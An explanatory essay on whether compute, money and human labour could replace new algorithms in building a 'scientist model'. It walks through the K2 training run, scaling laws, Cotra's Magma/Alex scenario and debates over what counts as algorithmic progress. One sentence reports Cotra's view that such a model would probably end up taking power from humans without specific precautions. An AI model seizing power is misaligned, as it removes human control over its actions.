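# Can compute, money and labour replace new algorithms in building capable AI models?

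## How a model is built and what it takes

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and behind agents that write software and run experiments. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during a long training process. A few companies build the strongest models and spend billions of dollars a year doing so. Researchers and forecasters disagree about what the next large gain in capability requires. Some think an organisation with enough computing power, money and human labour could achieve it with known training methods, while others think somebody must first discover a different kind of method. The answer affects how soon very capable systems might arrive and how many organisations could build one.

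Frontier AI companies publish little about how they train their models, so the clearest recent example comes from a university. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six models with *K2-Horizon* (2026), together with the training data, code and logs. The largest model has 375 billion parameters and uses about 23.6 billion of them for any one piece of text.

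### Pretraining

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a network that has not yet learned anything takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Gradient descent then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely. This cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. The K2 flagship was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, about 10 trillion of them written by other models. Nobody has to grade the predictions at this stage, because the next token in the text is the right answer.

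Most of the compute goes here. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For the K2 flagship that gives

6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The team used Nvidia H200 chips, which can each do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. At a third of that speed and an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the run would take around 1.8 million chip-hours and cost a little over $5 million. The real bill was larger, because this estimate leaves out trial runs, discarded training and the cost of generating the synthetic text. The run is still small by the standards of the leading companies. The largest that the research group Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026, Grok 4, used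 about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 200 times as much. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Pretraining also takes a lot of engineering. The K2 flagship's error sometimes jumped without warning, and the team rewound the run to an earlier saved copy 40 times. At one point the team restarted from the same copy more than 40 times before going back to an even earlier one, which got the run past the problem. The method is mostly old. The flagship is a Transformer, a network design from 2017, with refinements that other groups had published.

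Developers track progress in this stage by the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, but no real model can reach that because text is partly unpredictable.

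Loss falls in a regular way as compute grows. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to this pattern, and a simple one is

*L* = *E* + *a* / *C*ᵇ

where *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute, *E* is the floor that no amount of compute would get below, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from a series of smaller runs. If *b* were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11 percent of the remaining gap between the loss and the floor. Fuller versions treat model size and data separately. Regularities like this are what allow a developer to settle a large run in advance. The K2 Team chose its learning rates (the size of each parameter adjustment) and its mix of data from small experiments, since trying the alternatives at full size would have cost too much.

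A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but it doesn't directly predict what the model will be able to do. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its own models on a body of its internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and could use written-out reasoning productively. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37 percent to 47 percent over that whole range. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. It is also unknown how low the loss can go.

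### Imitation and distillation

A newly pretrained model continues documents but does not reliably carry out requests. Post-training is everything developers do to change this. The usual first step is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on worked examples. Each example is either a request followed by a good response or the full record of an agent solving a problem with software tools.

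The scarce input here is good demonstrations. Skilled people can write them, or a developer can collect them from a stronger model, which is distillation. The K2 Team mostly did the latter. It trained its flagship on 330 billion tokens of this material, about a fiftieth of the pretraining total, and generated the examples primarily with two other open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. (It also departed from the usual order: some demonstrations went in before reinforcement learning, but the main round of imitation came after it, to patch the weaknesses that testing had turned up.)

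Distillation can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities for about 3 percent of the compute. The best teacher is not necessarily the model with the best benchmark scores, as *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found for demonstrations used to train agents. The more basic limit is that someone must first build the teacher. A company at the front can distil from its own larger models, but no one else has a better model for it to distil from. Distillation is therefore much better evidence about how companies catch up than about how they get ahead.

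### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task without an example to copy, a grader scores the attempt, and gradient descent makes highly scored behaviour more likely. The task, the tools the model may use and the scoring method form an environment.

One of the K2 Team's environments imitates office work. For each task, the model makes 32 attempts in a sandboxed workspace containing documents and spreadsheets, writing and running code to produce the files it submits. A separate language model scores each submission against criteria for that task, and the training update then favours the attempts that scored above their group's average. During training on 5,600 such tasks, the average score rose from 69 to 80 percent. The team trained four more specialist models in broadly the same way, for web search, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions,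 then combined the parameters of all five into one model.

This stage needs a different mix of inputs from pretraining. It uses thousands of tasks rather than trillions of tokens, but every task needs a grader that can tell good work from bad. Some of the K2 graders are programs that check whether a response obeys a stated constraint, and others are language models that compare an answer with a reference solution. Engineering matters at least as much as in pretraining, because thousands of attempts have to run at once, each in its own sandbox. The K2 Team's main obstacle to adding more sandboxes was the speed at which its cloud provider's network could assign them addresses, which is an engineering problem rather than a scientific one.

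Work at one stage can also improve the results of the next. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes taking an open model and pretraining it further on code before RL. In a side experiment on a smaller model, this extra pretraining improved the results of RL. But post-training can also produce large gains on its own. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period must have come from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. That seems right, though loss on one company's code is a narrow measure.

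### Three kinds of labour

"Labour" covers three different jobs in this process, and arguments about whether money can buy capable AI often run them together.

Making tasks means writing problems, building the sandbox around them and producing demonstrations. Grading means judging how good an attempt was, or writing the program or instructions a machine uses to judge it. Developers can spend a lot of money on both without inventing anything. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including RL environments.

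Research labour is the work of finding better methods. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists the steps as developing ideas, creating tests to measure them, building systems that run experiments at scale, finding bugs, and adding successful changes to training. This work needs its own chips as well as people, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that developers use for research separately from what they use for training and serving customers.

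Hours of work predict output less reliably in research than in task-writing, and a hundred hours of research may yield nothing. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two over 82 recorded improvements. The evaluation group METR estimated that each one-percent speed-up had taken around 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR considers the figure very uncertain, and contributors told it that most of their time had gone into ideas that failed.

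The three jobs overlap somewhat. An engineer who writes a program to generate 5,600 office tasks is making tasks, but if the program relies on a trick nobody has tried before, the engineer is also doing research. AI now does some of the work in all three. The distinction still matters a lot here, because a company that hires ten thousand people to write and grade problems is scaling up a known method, while one that hires a thousand researchers is paying for new methods.

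### What "highly capable" means

The standard for a capable model here comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, which describes a "scientist model" that can do everything a human scientist could do at a computer, including looking things up, writing to colleagues, running design and mathematics software, writing code and training further AI models. Together, many copies could radically speed up research in fields such as chip design, biotechnology and AI itself. The standard is demanding, and a model that fell well short of it could still change many people's jobs.

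The strongest models of late 2026 are impressive by earlier standards. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, beat Fable 5.2 on a test of multi-step professional assignments at about a twentieth of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a specialised OpenAI security model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI's models have also settled mathematical questions that specialists had long worked on, and they do a growing share of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed,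 unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

These agents are not yet the scientist model. They managed 35 percent of the tasks that would take four to eight hours, and only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that they remain weak at research judgement and at planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a lot of work to correct. Benchmark results can look better. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could handle programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important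 Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such figures overstate what models can do with messier real work, and OpenAI's in-house figures from eight months later suggest the same.

*K2-Horizon* offers a first hint of how much building a capable model depends on methods that the leading companies keep to themselves. Its flagship uses almost entirely published techniques; the team put its two new attention mechanisms into a smaller model. On Toolathlon-Verified, a test of long tasks with software tools, the flagship scores 65.3, between two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models at 64.8 and 67.5. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scores 8.6, while the three closed models in the comparison score between 17 and 23. Those closed models were not their makers' best, and the K2 Team had help from a stronger teacher model. Part of that help came from *Kimi K3* (2026), whose developers credit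 changes in architecture, training and data with making it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor. The K2 result therefore combines known methods with help derived from newer ones, with a tiny fraction of the compute that a large company could use.

Suppose instead that one company had unlimited money for chips, task-writers and graders, but could use only published methods. How capable a model could it build?

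## The argument that compute, money and labour could be enough

Cotra argued in 2022 that such a company might be able to build the scientist model itself. Her essay is mainly about the danger of this kind of model, which she thinks would probably end up taking power from humans unless its developers took specific precautions. To make that case, she had to explain concretely how someone could build one soon with "very little innovation in techniques". Her explanation is still the clearest statement of the view that resources could be enough.

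### Magma and Alex

An imaginary company, Magma, wants a model that can do remote research work on an ordinary computer. The model, Alex, sees an image of the screen and responds with keystrokes, though Cotra expects a real system to use formats that suit machines better. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data. It then learns to imitate people, perhaps from recordings of Magma employees' screens and keystrokes. By this point Alex does roughly the sort of thing a person would do at a computer, rather than pressing random keys.

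Reinforcement learning is supposed to do the rest. Each attempt at a task is an episode, a long string of steps. At every step Alex observes something, acts, and sometimes receives a reward. Training adjusts Alex to maximise

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

up to the end of the episode, where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ is a number at or just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

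Alex trains on tasks from many fields. On a maths problem, it earns more reward for a correct answer and for a quick one. In programming, it earns reward for code that runs efficiently, has no bugs that a compiler or reviewer can catch, and is written in good style. Its reward for business advice depends on how sensible the advice sounds to evaluators and how things go when people follow it. Cotra calls this approach human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT). Human evaluators decide what counts as good work, even when they defer to an automatic measure such as a game score. Cotra compares them to a boss who relies heavily on sales figures to judge an employee.

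Developers had already used all of these techniques by 2022. GPT-3 learned by predicting text, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, started by imitating human players. Developers had also used human feedback to teach models to follow instructions, and had trained game-playing programs with automatic rewards for years. Alex would differ from these systems in the variety and difficulty of its tasks, the scale and quality of its data, and its size and architecture. Cotra concludes that a team with the right untrained network, a great deal of compute and the money to hire a huge amount of human labour could potentially train something like Alex right away. The project would be enormous, but the technical work would be "only generating tasks, feeding them into the model, and updating it with gradient descent".

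This conclusion is a bit weaker than it sounds, because the team starts with a network that already has the appropriate architecture, and finding one could itself take research. Cotra also leaves some techniques out of the recipe because nobody had yet used them successfully on leading models, including advanced schemes in which AI systems help people supervise work that is too hard for them to judge alone. She is interested in these schemes for safety, but they matter for capability too. If nobody could grade research properly without one, known methods would not be enough.

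Cotra assumes that HFDT scales far enough, which she calls plausible but doesn't defend. She says it could fail because the model might have to be too large to afford, developers might be unable to produce tasks that are hard and varied enough, or the optimisation itself might run into trouble. In her main forecast, progress is instead slower, different models specialise in different work, and developers keep training their systems for years on the experience of earlier versions already in use. She offers HFDT as a salient guess for the case where very powerful AI arrives within a few years and no "unknown unknowns" turn up.

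### Four premises

Without the story, the argument needs four premises:

1. Known methods improve a large network on any task that someone can pose and score.
2. Training on enough varied, hard tasks gives a model skill on tasks it has not seen.
3. Money can obtain the compute, the tasks and the grading at the quality this requires.
4. No unknown obstacle requires a new idea.

If training improved Alex only on the tasks Magma had posed, Alex would be good at a very long list of jobs and worth a lot of money. But research consists largely of problems that nobody has set before, so the scientist model depends on skill carrying over to new tasks. Cotra expects this because of how language models learn. A model that only had to predict wedding announcements in the *New York Times* could memorise them. One that has to predict many kinds of text very accurately has too much to memorise, and does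 better by learning general principles, such as how cause and effect work and how people behave. She expects a wide range of hard RL tasks to have a similar effect. That's plausible, but the evidence from text may not apply to RL, because developers have trillions of tokens of text and far fewer good RL tasks.

The premise about money depends on both Magma's budget and whether what it needs is available to buy. Magma can always hire more graders, but it gains little from them if none can tell a promising research plan from a bad one.

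The premise about unknown obstacles would be redundant if the other three held without exception, but the evidence for those three comes from models weaker than Alex and from tasks easier than running a research programme. The last premise assumes that the same pattern continues outside the range that anyone has tested. No argument can settle that in advance, though the assumption becomes safer as models get closer to the target.

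### Earlier arguments for scale

Cotra's recipe drew on an older idea, that computation tends to beat ingenuity. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) drew this lesson from 70 years of AI research. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, observed that researchers usually plan as if their compute were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of a problem into the program. This helps for a while, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a more general method that can use more of it wins. In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go about 20 years later, helped by programs that learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural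 networks displaced hand-designed methods of finding edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that two kinds of method, search and learning, seem to scale without limit.

This record is good evidence that general methods overtake hand-built ones. It is much weaker evidence that researchers already have all the general methods they need, because somebody had to invent the winning method in each of these fields. Sutton himself expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview with Patel from September 2025, he agreed that language models use massive computation but added that they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He thinks a system should act, see what happens and keep adjusting, which language models don't do in ordinary use.

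Patel replied that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience, because it gets some answers right from the beginning and training can build on those. Models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, since working out the consequences of assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. He also said that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, because people get locked into it. That last point seems the weakest, because current models already learn by trial and error in the RL stage of training, which works far better when the model sometimes succeeds at the start.

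Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) made a more specific prediction, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2 but still had a simple, fairly old design. It could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had built in. Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. A weaker version, which Branwen attributed to Google's DeepMind, is that researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece and can then scale up each piece.

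Branwen also proposed a mechanism. A large network can represent many different solutions to the same problem, and memorised answers are the quickest to learn. A short table of sums takes up less room than a general procedure for addition, but a table that covered all the arithmetic on the internet would be enormous, so with enough data the general procedure becomes the simpler solution. Branwen cited video game experiments in which agents trained on hundreds of levels got worse at levels they had not seen, while agents trained on thousands began to generalise. New levels of the same game are very different from new scientific problems, but Cotra's recipe relies on this kind of effect.

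Branwen argued that the most valuable abilities learned in pretraining account for a very small part of the loss. Branwen measured loss in bits per character. A model that has learned only letter and space frequencies needs about 5 bits per character, one that writes human-sounding sentences needs 1 to 2, and people need about 0.7. Guessing at random between "he" and "she" adds one bit, or under 0.02 bits per character in a 70-character sentence, although every reader would notice the mistake. If errors of understanding add so little to the loss, a model that matched people's loss would have to understand a great deal.

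Branwen called this reasoning logically impeccable but had never found it convincing, because closing the gap might have taken more text than exists, an absurdly large model, or a different architecture. He was persuaded when GPT-3's loss kept falling along the curve that researchers had fitted to much smaller models. He then asked whether people would soon be discussing a Transformer 100 times larger, trained on text, images and video, as the backbone of an RL agent working on thousands of tasks. An editorial note from October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." The forecast of what developers would build was good, but it doesn't show how many new ideas they needed.

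In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) tried to estimate how much compute would be enough. (An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten.) Kokotajlo asked what developers could have built by the end of 2020, using the ideas of the time, if computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. The developers who trained GPT-3 and AlphaStar with about 10²³ FLOP each could then have used 10³⁵.

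Kokotajlo sketched five projects:

- a network the size of a human brain that learns to play 30,000 video games, reads the internet and talks to billions of people
- a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, with a large organisation of copies that divide up problems and check the results
- a simulated world in which intelligent creatures evolve
- an automated design system that tests and improves engineering products in detailed simulations
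- a search through simulated brains for one that learns to behave intelligently

Kokotajlo gave this world a 90 percent chance of getting AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra's 2020 forecasting model implied about 50 percent. Both figures rest heavily on intuition. Kokotajlo, a philosopher by training, warned that an AI scientist might judge the projects differently.

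Kokotajlo included the evolution project in case current networks lack some essential ingredient, which the project would try to find by brute force. This sets it apart from the other projects and from Magma's plan, which is to do without such a discovery. Even the imagined compute budget might be too small for it. Cotra had estimated that a full rerun of evolution would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP, a million times the budget, so the developers would need a much more efficient version.

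### At some price, or at a price someone can pay

Kokotajlo thought it obvious that some amount of compute would be enough, and that the real dispute was about whether a "large but not too large" amount would do. (One of the reasons given for this, that neural networks can approximate any function, is too quick. The theorems show that a suitable network exists, and gradient descent might still fail to find it.) This is an important distinction, and people who say that resources are enough can mean at least three things:

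- Known methods would work at some price, however absurd.
- They would work at a price that a company or government could pay.
- Resources, more than new algorithms, explain most of the progress AI has made so far.

If a payable price is enough then some price is enough, of course. Otherwise, none of these claims follows from another.

Suppose known methods really did need 10³⁵ FLOP. At the same chip price and speed as in the K2 estimate, a dollar buys about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the bill would be

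10³⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁷) ≈ $2.5 × 10¹⁷,

or about 2,000 times the world's annual economic output. The price of compute would have to fall by a factor of 250,000 to bring the run down to a trillion dollars. In that case resources would be enough in principle, and this would be of no use to Magma. The historical claim could be true at the same time: scaling might have driven nearly all progress so far and still run out of money well before the scientist model.

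Magma could also succeed even if the historical claim is false. New algorithms might account for most past progress, while the ones researchers have already found might be enough from now on. So the record of past progress is only indirectly relevant to Magma's chances.

With hindsight, 10³⁵ looks generous. The largest training run that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026 was about 200 million times smaller, and models on that scale already do a meaningful share of AI research. But they use methods that researchers developed after 2020, so we can't infer from them how much compute the 2020 methods would have needed.

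Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has defended the affordable version more recently. *Why is everyone in AI talking about the end of work?* quotes his conversation with Patel, in which he argued that even if algorithmic progress stalled, current algorithms would be "sufficient to automate white collar work" with enough of the right kinds of data. He thought this would easily be worth the cost, given what employers spend on salaries. White-collar work is an easier target than the scientist model because many people already do and can demonstrate much of it. It is less clear whether anyone can get the right data for original research.

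### The early objection

Cotra had the impression that many machine-learning researchers would bet on something like HFDT. Some disagreed sharply, and one put the chance of HFDT producing the scientist model at approximately zero, expecting that significant breakthroughs were still missing. The objection concerned five parts of research: generating hypotheses, thinking of experiments, choosing which ones to run, deciding which hypothesis the results support, and judging whether the finished paper is any good. In all five, people find it hard to give good feedback, rewards are rare, and episodes can be extremely long. RL from human feedback had worked where episodes were short and feedback was frequent and accurate.

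These are difficulties for the method. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its value. Setting γ to 1 avoids this, but a single score at the end still doesn't show which of the thousand actions were good. A model can also struggle to get any reward at all. If it solves a task once in 10,000 attempts and makes 32 attempts at a time, about 99.7 percent of those batches will contain no success to reinforce.

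The reply was that someone could have made much the same argument about language models in 2017, when the Transformer was new, and that models could now do many of the tasks that had seemed out of reach then. Progress would also be easier in fields such as mathematics, where checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The critic answered that, by this reasoning, nobody could ever conclude that a breakthrough was necessary. The critic added that the original Transformer paper had already shown large gains from a bigger model, while early work on human feedback gave no similar sign that scale would solve the problem of rare rewards.

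The prediction about mathematics was right, as AI systems have since proved theorems that specialists had long sought. A chance of approximately zero now looks much too low. But the critic was also right about the weaknesses, as OpenAI's research agents are still poor at research judgement and at planning experiments. The progress since 2022 supports the argument that resources could be enough only if it came from scaling up the same methods rather than changing them.

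### The recipe and current practice

Developers have broadly done what Cotra described. The flagship model in *K2-Horizon* was trained through prediction, imitation and RL on a range of tasks. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes models that operate a computer through its graphical interface, much as Alex does. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes a system meant to turn real software projects into millions of training tasks. A model can take up to 200 turns on a task, and a script then checks whether it passed. The system's developers also applied their method to Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a flagship model, to improve its coding.

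The biggest departure from Cotra's account is that people do less of the work. Cotra expected automatic rewards to play a part but thought human feedback would be especially important. *AgentOmnia* (2026) scores attempts with fixed rules when it can compare an answer with a reference. Otherwise, a language model grades them against written criteria. People still decide what the criteria should reward, but they don't have to read every attempt. *UI-Mate* also automated the writing of tasks, because writing them by hand was expensive. So Magma would probably need fewer people and more compute than Cotra imagined. Running the models that do the grading has become a major bottleneck in this kind of training, according to *AgentOmnia*.

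Current models also depend more on their predecessors. Cotra had Magma train Alex from scratch in one giant run, mostly to keep the story simple, whereas the K2 Team relied on other models for much of its pretraining text and most of its demonstrations. The team also added a stage between pretraining and post-training that Cotra's outline doesn't include. It trained the flagship on a further 1.9 trillion tokens, including records of agents at work, and raised the amount of text the model can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000. A long research task would not fit within the original limit.

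Other additions look more like new ideas. Cotra's outline doesn't specifically cover having models write out long reasoning before they answer, which Mowshowitz credits with much of OpenAI's progress after GPT-4. Rare rewards have also remained a problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that rare, hard-to-verify rewards make RL on long tasks stall or collapse. Researchers have responded with methods that work out which steps in an attempt deserve credit, give the model extra information during training, or create new tasks from its past failures. Some of the trouble is more mundane. In one study that the survey covers, models could still use their tools well, but formatting errors hid the gains from training.

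Cotra assumed that the high-level training strategy could stay the same while models grew and tasks got harder. That has held up well so far, since all of these systems still learn by gradient descent from predictions, examples and scored attempts. But developers have had to work out many new techniques within that strategy, which a company restricted to the methods of 2022 could not have used.

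## What counts as a new algorithm

How many of those techniques were new algorithms depends on how broadly one uses the term. Forecasters often divide AI progress into what came from more compute and what did not, and call the whole remainder "algorithmic progress". Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, objected that much of this remainder is really better training data. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, split it into five categories:

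- changes to the core learning algorithm, such as the design of the network or the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter adjustments)
- techniques that let a model handle much longer texts
- "optimizations" that make training cheaper on a particular hardware setup
- better data, including expert-written examples and distillation
- changes that are hard to express as efficiency, such as learning from human preferences, long reasoning and the use of tools

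Byrnes has never trained a language model, wrote this analysis quickly, and revised it heavily after criticism. The categories are still useful, but they group changes by the part of the process they affect. For Magma, what matters is whether somebody had to make a discovery that money alone would not have produced.

### A definition

A training method is a new algorithm as of a given date if it changes what a model learns from the same data with the same number of operations, and if nobody could have arrived at it by that date just by trying different settings of a known method. The date matters because Magma may use anything that other people have already published.

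This definition leaves out four things that people often count as algorithmic progress. Running an old method at larger scale uses more operations, as when OpenAI made GPT-3 by enlarging GPT-2. Better settings, such as a better learning rate, don't count because developers already know which settings exist and can pay for trial runs to search through them. Engineering for particular hardware makes the same training run finish sooner. Better data gives the same method different examples to learn from.

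Developers doing this work can usually see what to try next, so spending on it produces progress more reliably than spending on a search for a method nobody has thought of. Still, none of the work is easy, and some of it takes years.

Data is the hardest of the four to separate from algorithms, because someone may have to invent a way of producing it. A commenter on Byrnes's post gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from games it played against itself. It would be odd to credit its success to data collection. A new procedure for making or choosing training examples can be an algorithm, even though the examples themselves are not.

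### The case for data

Millidge's best example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. The two have nearly identical designs and training setups, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to teach the skills that people test. Millidge thinks Llama 2 would probably still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008. If so, part of the improvement is narrower than benchmark scores suggest, although few people need a model to be good at such posts.

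Millidge based this on experience in the field, without detailed evidence, and proposed checking it by combining old and new training recipes with old and new datasets while holding compute fixed. Patel and Han (2026) ran much the same experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on many combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. From 2019 to 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

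That's good evidence for Millidge's view, but only for small models. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 200,000 times less than the K2 flagship. Small models have little capacity to spare, so they probably gain more from careful filtering than large ones do. Patel and Han also argue that efficiency is the wrong way to judge most work on models. Large training runs tend to fail because the adjustments to the parameters explode or vanish, or because the chips run out of memory. Much research on model design has gone into preventing these failures, and its main benefit was to let developers use more compute. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP would show little of that benefit.

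If data did drive most of the gains, that is fairly encouraging for Magma. Patel and Han relay the observation that researchers could find many of the improvements by training models on different selections of data and keeping whichever works best. A company can pay for that kind of search, but the search can't continue forever with the same source, and most of the datasets in the study were selections from one public crawl of the web.

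### Hard cases

The Transformer clearly passes the test. Before 2017, strong language models were often LSTMs, networks that read one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. In a Transformer, each token can draw directly on any earlier token, so training can process a whole passage at once. Changing an LSTM's settings cannot produce this design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small versions of both and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. People still had to invent the Transformer, although chips that do many operations in parallel made it practical to train.

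The Chinchilla correction is closer to a better setting than to a new algorithm. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data. With 100 times as much compute, the rule recommends about 29 times as many parameters and only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers, who named their model Chinchilla, found that both should grow about equally, or roughly 10 times each in this example. The earlier rule was wrong partly because the team extrapolated from small models. Byrnes suggests that the mistake survived for two years because it cost little until training runs became huge, and because exposing it took a set of expensive runs. The correction was a discovery about training, but it didn't introduce a new training method. Developers could already choose the model size and the amount of data, and they found the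 right balance by a known procedure that mainly required money.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can hold more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. The K2 flagship fits this pattern, using only a fraction of its parameters at a time. Researchers had the basic idea by the early 1990s. Later they worked out how to spread tokens evenly across the sub-networks while keeping training stable, and chips with more memory and faster connections made the approach practical for very large models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this design cuts compute about twofold, and Byrnes allows perhaps threefold for recent versions. The balancing methods count as new algorithms, though fairly modest ones, but adding more sub-networks once those methods work counts only as scaling.

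FlashAttention fails the test, although a computer scientist would rightly call it a new algorithm. Ordinary attention, the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to each other, computes a score for every pair of tokens and writes the whole table of scores to the chip's slow main memory. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory. It gives the same answer, so the model learns the same thing. For Magma, it mostly saves chips and time. Byrnes cites a threefold speed-up for some training setups.

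The saving becomes necessary when texts are long enough. For a text of 512,000 tokens, the K2 flagship's limit, one full table would have about 260 billion entries, more than a single H200 chip can store. Other techniques for long texts change the network itself. Multi-head latent attention, for example, keeps a compressed record of earlier tokens, so it counts as a new algorithm. Byrnes thinks such techniques are probably very important but found no good estimate of how much they matter.

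Learning from human preferences also counts. People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and RL uses its predictions as the reward. Researchers had to work out how to turn these comparisons into a training signal, and had done so by 2017 on simulated robots and video games. Large-scale pretraining later produced models that could write several sensible answers for people to compare. By then, applying the method took little extra compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that the extra training behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, took about 0.3 percent of the original training compute.

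Reasoning models are much harder to classify. They combine policy gradients, a decades-old family of RL methods, with tasks whose answers a program can check and a strong pretrained model. The pretrained model had been the missing part. Millidge calls the success of RL substantially a data breakthrough because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company developed reasoning models because GPT-4 could already make good use of written-out reasoning.

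So pretraining made the old ingredients usable, and the discovery was that rewarding a pretrained model for correct final answers teaches it to reason at greater length and solve problems it previously could not. Developers have since added new techniques, such as GRPO, which does without the second network that earlier methods used to estimate how well an attempt was going. The commenter who raised AlphaGo Zero also seems right to argue that the credit here is hard to divide between data and algorithms, since checkable tasks were useless for this purpose until someone had a method that could learn from them.

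Whether reasoning models count as a new algorithm relative to 2022 depends on how one reads Cotra's recipe. Her outline did not mention long reasoning, but Magma would have rewarded Alex for correct answers in mathematics anyway, and a large enough run might have produced long reasoning without anyone planning it. Reasoning models are therefore a borderline case, and they are also one of the most important advances since Cotra wrote.

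### Is knowing that one should scale a discovery?

Developers copied reasoning models quickly. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months. Part of OpenAI's discovery was that the approach was worth a large investment, and people disagree about how to classify that knowledge.

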